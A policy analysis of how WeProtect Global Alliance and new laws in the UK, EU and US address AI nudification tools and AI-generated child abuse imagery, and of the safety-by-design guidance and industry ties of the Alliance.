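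The UK government announced its plan to outlaw nudifying tools in December 2025. On 6 February, four days before No to Nudify, it became an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, as the legal guide *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) explains. Ministers published the text of the tool ban on 23 February. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) traced the ban to the December strategy and to an amendment by Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords, and didn't mention No to Nudify.

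The resulting offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has applied in England and Wales since 29 June and carries up to three years in prison. It covers anyone who makes or supplies a tool that a reasonable person would consider to be for generating fake intimate images. The ministers wanted it to apply whether or not the person depicted had consented, but suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, so a service with strict consent checks might escape conviction.

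| | No to Nudify | EU ban | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated tools | Ban development, distribution, possession and commercial use | Ban on sale, launch and use for the prohibited purpose | Offence to make, adapt or supply |
| General AI systems | No release without "proven protections" | Banned if misuse is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Depends on the reasonable-person test and the steps taken to prevent misuse |
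| Possession | Banned, with safeguards for children | Not covered | Covered only for tools made to produce CSAM |
| Access | Stores, hosts and internet providers must block | No separate blocking duty in the ban | Hosts must remove a tool once they know of it |

The UK's separate possession offence covers tools made or adapted to create CSAM and carries a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as not in force. The offence has defences for people who received the tool without asking for it or didn't know what it was, but none for children. The Act also requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a notification, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

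### The United States, app stores and early enforcement

US federal law has concentrated on the images. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't ban nudify tools. The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, a date Congress had set long before the No to Nudify call.

On the same day, 54 organisations asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. UltraViolet Action's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 54 Organizations* (2026) accuses the two companies of hosting nudifying apps and directing users to them through advertisements and search algorithms. It cites research by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found dozens of apps in the companies' stores that could make sexual deepfakes, many of them rated as suitable for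 young children. UltraViolet is campaigning against both companies, so its claims about their motives need some caution. The age ratings, however, are easy to check, and rating a nudifying app as suitable for four-year-olds is a clear failure of store review.

When the EU ban took effect, the European Commission sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta. Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

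Early enforcement looks weak. On the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research for the Greens reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. The one site that appeared to be offline was governed by Estonian law. A first-day check can't show that the ban has failed, but the operators had known the date since July. Many national authorities may also be unready to act, since by June only eight of the 27 member states had named the bodies that would police the ban.

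## What does the Alliance ask of AI developers, and how has it worked with them?

The Alliance asks technology companies to design products with children in mind, look actively for abuse on their services and report openly on what they find. It gives little advice specific to generative AI. A developer will learn more about training or testing an image model from principles that Thorn helped write in 2024. The Alliance has worked with Google, Snap, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, but the public record doesn't link that work to any measurable change at an AI developer.

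### Safety by design

In WeProtect Global Alliance's 2025 report, safety by design starts with a question for everyone who builds a digital product: "what would we do differently if we knew the end user was a child?" The approach makes companies responsible for ensuring their products don't harm children. It covers all digital products, because children often use products meant for adults.

The report lists five main features. While designing a product, companies carry out child rights impact assessments (structured reviews of how it affects children's rights). They set strict privacy defaults. They involve children in designing and testing products, and explain those products clearly. They build in protections such as parental controls, limits on who can contact a child and blocks on money transfers. Finally, they account for the results through transparency reports, moderation and a working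 complaints process. All of this should work equally well in every region and language in which the company offers the product. One interviewee complained that social media accounts in Latin America have weaker safeguards than those in the US and UK.

The question suits a companion chatbot, where the child who might be harmed is the one typing, but it suits an image generator much less well. The child most at risk from an image generator is usually the one in the photograph, who may never have heard of the product and whom parental controls or contact limits do not protect. A better question for these products would be what the company would do differently if it knew the person in the picture was a child.

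### The recommendations, the framework and the issue page

The 2025 report has four recommendations for technology companies:

- Put children's safety first in company culture, decisions and staff training, and support the moderators who deal with abuse.
- Make safety by design the default, with impact assessments during development and safe consultation of children and survivors.
- Disclose every material effect on children's rights in each country of operation, share anonymised safety data with researchers and regulators, and build independent accountability into corporate governance.
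- Detect and disrupt abuse with tools such as hash matching, warning messages and grooming detection, and give children reporting channels that lead to quick action.

The digital safety part of the Prevention Framework sorts much the same actions into the stages of preventing, detecting and responding to harm. It also asks companies to use common terms and metrics, so that outsiders can compare them, and to work together to remove CSAM. The framework doesn't rank the actions by strength of evidence, which the Alliance says is not yet possible, so a start-up with one safety engineer has to decide for itself what to do first.

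Neither the four recommendations nor the digital safety part of the framework mentions generative AI, so developers have to work out how all of the guidance applies to it. The general wording is defensible because it stays useful for longer than advice about one technology.

WeProtect Global Alliance's issue page lists six brief actions on AI. Four of them, such as equal legal treatment of real and synthetic material, are mainly jobs for governments, police, schools and academics. The other two, better detection tools and "tech responsibility", concern companies more directly. Under "tech responsibility", the Alliance tells platforms that host or share AI-generated content to detect and block harmful material and to ensure that nobody misuses AI tools for exploitation. This offers very little guidance to a laboratory that trains a model but hosts no content.

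### The 2024 principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human

In April 2024, the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched safety by design principles for developing, deploying and maintaining generative AI models. The Alliance did not write these principles or collect the companies' commitments, but its 2025 report refers readers to a related Thorn checklist.

The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024) names Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. All Tech Is Human's announcement, carried on Benton Institute's *David Polgar*, adds Anthropic, Civitai, Metaphysic, Mistral AI and Stability AI. xAI is not on that list, and the basic weakness of a voluntary pledge is that it doesn't bind companies that don't sign it.

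The first annual review, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), reports that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed access to hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery. They also filtered several training datasets and showed users millions of warning messages. Thorn concludes that safety by design works when companies apply it rigorously.

The figures can't support that conclusion. Companies reported them to Thorn, which didn't verify them, and the summary gives no baseline. A count of blocked attempts doesn't show how many others succeeded, and it goes up if more people try.

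In the review, Thorn found that model-hosting sites still don't consistently check uploads, and search engines still don't consistently remove abusive tools from their results. Thorn had also not yet seen meaningful safeguards against using AI coding tools to build nudifying apps.

### One image model, from training to monitoring

Suppose a company wants to build a model that creates and edits realistic pictures of people.

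**Training data.** In its 2025 recommendations, the Alliance asks the company to start an impact assessment but doesn't mention training data. It gave more specific advice in 2023, when it suggested using hash lists to clean the data. According to Thorn, general filters for adult content can miss abuse imagery, so developers also need specialised detection tools and expert review.

Even if the training data contains no child sexual abuse material, a model that learns what children look like from ordinary photographs and learns about sex from adult pornography may be able to combine the two. A company could reduce this risk by leaving out one kind of material, and for a general image model the obvious choice is the pornography. The Alliance's recommendations don't address this decision, though it may be the most important one at this stage.

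**Testing before release.** The Alliance wants children and young people to help test products. This makes sense for a privacy setting or a reporting button, but nobody should ask a child to test whether a model will produce abuse imagery. Adults have to do that, and in many countries they could commit an offence if the model produced it. Thorn therefore wants independent evaluations, with public-private partnerships that allow testers to work lawfully. The Alliance refers companies to a UNICEF toolbox for impact assessments, which includes a template. The Alliance does not say who should try to get past a model's safeguards, what counts as a pass, or whether a failure should stop the release.

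At the release stage, the Alliance's most useful requirement is that safety features work in every language. A company fails this requirement if its filter blocks a request in English but allows the same request in Khmer, and it can easily check for this before launch.

The Alliance doesn't say in its recommendations whether or how a company should release downloadable weights. Thorn, by contrast, expects an open model to come with the same data cleaning, misuse testing and user reporting as a closed one, and it wants developers to research safeguards that survive tampering. It also reports that people can easily strip simple metadata showing where an image came from, and that almost no open-source releases include provenance measures. This is a problem for the Alliance's 2023 suggestion that generated images carry watermarks, at least for open models.

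The Alliance's most specific requests concern monitoring after release. It says developers should block abusive requests in real time, display warnings, direct people to help and act quickly on reports. Their transparency reports could include how many users stopped after a warning or clicked through to a support service.

Some evidence suggests the warnings work. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, tested them on Pornhub's UK site with the IWF and the site's owner, Aylo. A warning and a chatbot appeared when someone searched for a banned term, which happened 2.8 million times over 18 months. The evaluation found that in 82% of sessions involving searches for illegal content, users then left, ended the session or switched to legal material. Searches for CSAM rose when the chatbot was off for a month. Only 1,656 people asked for information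 about the helpline, so the messages probably deterred far more people than they brought into treatment. An image generator could show a similar message when someone requests abuse imagery, although people who type such requests may respond differently from people using a search box.

The Alliance asks for reporting channels inside the product, but a child in a fake image may not have an account, so the channel has to be open to everyone. The Alliance's call for common metrics is also less precise than what Thorn asks for. Thorn wants companies that report a case to NCMEC to state whether the file is AI-generated, AI-altered or unaltered, and to include the prompt if they have one. Labels like Thorn's would have prevented much of the confusion over the 2025 CyberTipline figures.

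### Members, money and seats

Companies that create software can join WeProtect Global Alliance, according to its *Alliance membership information*, so AI developers qualify. The Alliance's review of 2024 names Discord among that year's new members, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft are members.

Snap has more formal influence in the Alliance than any other technology company. Besides its board seat and 2024 grant, its head of platform safety, Jacqueline Beauchere, chairs the Alliance's private sector reference group. The group meets twice a year and, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Technology companies*, gives members a chance to influence what the Alliance produces. Beauchere also sits on the Tech Coalition's board, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jacqueline Beauchere*.

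Jess Lishak represented the Tech Coalition on the 15-person steering committee for the 2025 report. Google and Snap contributed views to the research. The report states that such support doesn't imply endorsement of its contents. Snap is the only large technology company among the donors named in the Alliance's 2024 accounts. The 2025 accounts don't break down income by donor.

At the Abu Dhabi summit in 2024, OpenAI's child safety lead, Chelsea Carlson, joined NCMEC and the Tech Coalition on a panel about AI-generated CSAM. In another session, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, Courtney Gregoire, argued for building safety into technology from the start. WeProtect Global Alliance's record of the two sessions contains no new promise from either company.

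| Company | 2024 principles | Known contact with the Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Committed | Board seat; contributed to the 2025 report |
| Microsoft | Committed | Summit speaker in 2024; white paper in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Committed | Summit speaker in 2024 |
| Meta | Committed | Spoke at a 2024 member webinar on financial sexual extortion |
| Stability AI | Committed | Signed the same joint statement in 2023 |
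| Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Metaphysic, Mistral AI | Committed | None known |
| Snap | Not on the list | Board seat; 2024 grant; chairs the private sector group; contributed to the 2025 report; signed the 2023 statement |

### Two joint texts

In October 2023, the Alliance signed a joint statement on AI and child sexual abuse led by the UK government. The opening paragraph cites the Alliance's 2023 Global Threat Assessment, but there is no sign that the Alliance drafted the text. The other signatories included the IWF, NCMEC, Thorn, the US Justice Department and the Australian and German governments (UK Government, *Joint Statement*, 2023). Stability AI, two smaller AI organisations (LAION and Ontocord.AI) and the platforms Snapchat, TikTok and OnlyFans also signed, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft did not.

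The signatories declared that companies developing the most advanced AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They encouraged everyone involved to be open about their plans to measure and reduce the risk of misuse by offenders. The declaration included no deadline or specific safeguard, so a company could sign it without changing anything.

The Alliance had a closer role in a Microsoft white paper on abusive AI-generated content. Microsoft says in its *Letter to the European Commission and European Parliament on Protecting the Public*, sent on 20 March 2025, that it drafted the paper in consultation with five organisations, including the Alliance and the IWF. Iain Drennan's name appears at the end under the words "In consultation with".

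Microsoft asked the EU to adopt its revised directive on child sexual abuse, set up an expert taskforce on AI-enabled exploitation and hold a yearly policy dialogue with young people. It also wanted talks on extending a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, which gave companies a legal basis for voluntarily scanning for child sexual abuse material. Microsoft also proposed examining a ban on removing the metadata that shows where content came from.

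These are reasonable requests, but the EU would have to carry out nearly all of them. None of the letter's recommendations would require Microsoft or any other developer to test a model before release or publish its failure rate. The Alliance was consulted on the paper but didn't write it, so the omission reflects Microsoft's priorities more than the Alliance's. Still, Microsoft got a respected child-protection body's backing for recommendations that would require little of companies like itself.

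### What the Alliance gains and risks

The Alliance has strong reasons to work with companies. It can't order a developer to change a filter, but a safety manager there may be able to. Companies also know things that outsiders don't. The best example in the 2025 report is Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies share hashes, web addresses and usernames linked to abuse. When one platform finds an offender, others can check their own services. The Tech Coalition says that in 2024 this sharing led companies to act against more than 100,000 accounts.

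Some companies also do more than the law requires. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would keep detecting and reporting CSAM after the EU's privacy exemption expired in April 2026, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap pledge to continue voluntary CSAM detection* (2026). Their pledge is evidence against the idea that companies act only when forced, although continuing existing work is easier than delaying a new product.

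One example in the 2025 report suggests that voluntary guidance has a limited effect, though the report doesn't test whether companies generally wait for legal pressure. In 2024 the Cambodian government trained 48 technology companies on protecting children online. Four of them then added child protection to their internal policies and wrote a code of conduct for staff. The Alliance presents this as good practice, but the other 44 apparently didn't go that far. xAI fits the same pattern, since it restricted Grok only after a public scandal.

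Industry representatives told the researchers that safety by design need not conflict with commercial interests. One wanted legal "safe harbours", with strict conditions, so that companies could test detection tools without breaking the law. Civil society also warned that some mandatory reporting laws can hinder fast voluntary reports. Both points are arguments for writing laws carefully, but not good reasons to leave basic safeguards to each company's choice. The Alliance agrees to the extent that it wants governments to set up regulators that can impose sanctions.

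There are some grounds to suspect that closeness to industry has softened what the Alliance asks. The recommendations to companies contain no deadlines or minimum standards. The report's examples of safety by design include products from Google and Snapchat, with no evidence of how well they work. The report also features tools made by Thorn, another funder with a board seat. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Tech industry*, a page of resources, repeats without comment Meta's claim that its improvements led to a 75% increase in reports from teenagers on Messenger.

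But No to Nudify is strong evidence against this. It demands that companies release nothing capable of nudification without proven protections, which would apply to Google's own image models, and the Alliance signed it with Google on its board. A simpler explanation for the vague recommendations is that hundreds of governments, companies and charities find it easiest to agree on general language. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Policy Board Meeting Summary, June 2021* (2021) records a Board discussion about how to balance a "big tent" with "meaningful, actionable results".

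The risk could grow, because WeProtect Global Alliance's *Board Meeting Summary, December 2025* (2025) sets a goal of at least five new donors a year and lists the private sector as a possible source. The Alliance should publish what each company gives, as it did for 2024. It could also reserve its new top membership level for developers that publish independent test results, which would give companies a reason to do more than attend meetings.

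### Changes at developers

AI developers have taken new steps on child safety, but they mostly mention organisations other than the Alliance. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) credits feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and a group of US state attorneys general. In November 2026 the company released a tool for detecting CSAM and guidance for other developers (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). That month it also pledged $2 million for research through a separate coalition on children's rights and AI (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). Anthropic is a member of the IWF, and Stability AI joined the Tech Coalition after taking part in one of its programmes in 2025.

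Thorn says its advice helped get two requirements into the EU's code of practice for AI: developers must document how they remove CSAM from training data, and they must treat CSAM as a systemic risk.

No comparable result at a developer or in a code for developers can be traced to the Alliance. It may still have had an effect, because its reports and meetings reach many of the same people, and private persuasion is rarely recorded. The Alliance cannot yet demonstrate such an effect, because its Board approved a plan to develop a full set of impact measures only in December 2025.
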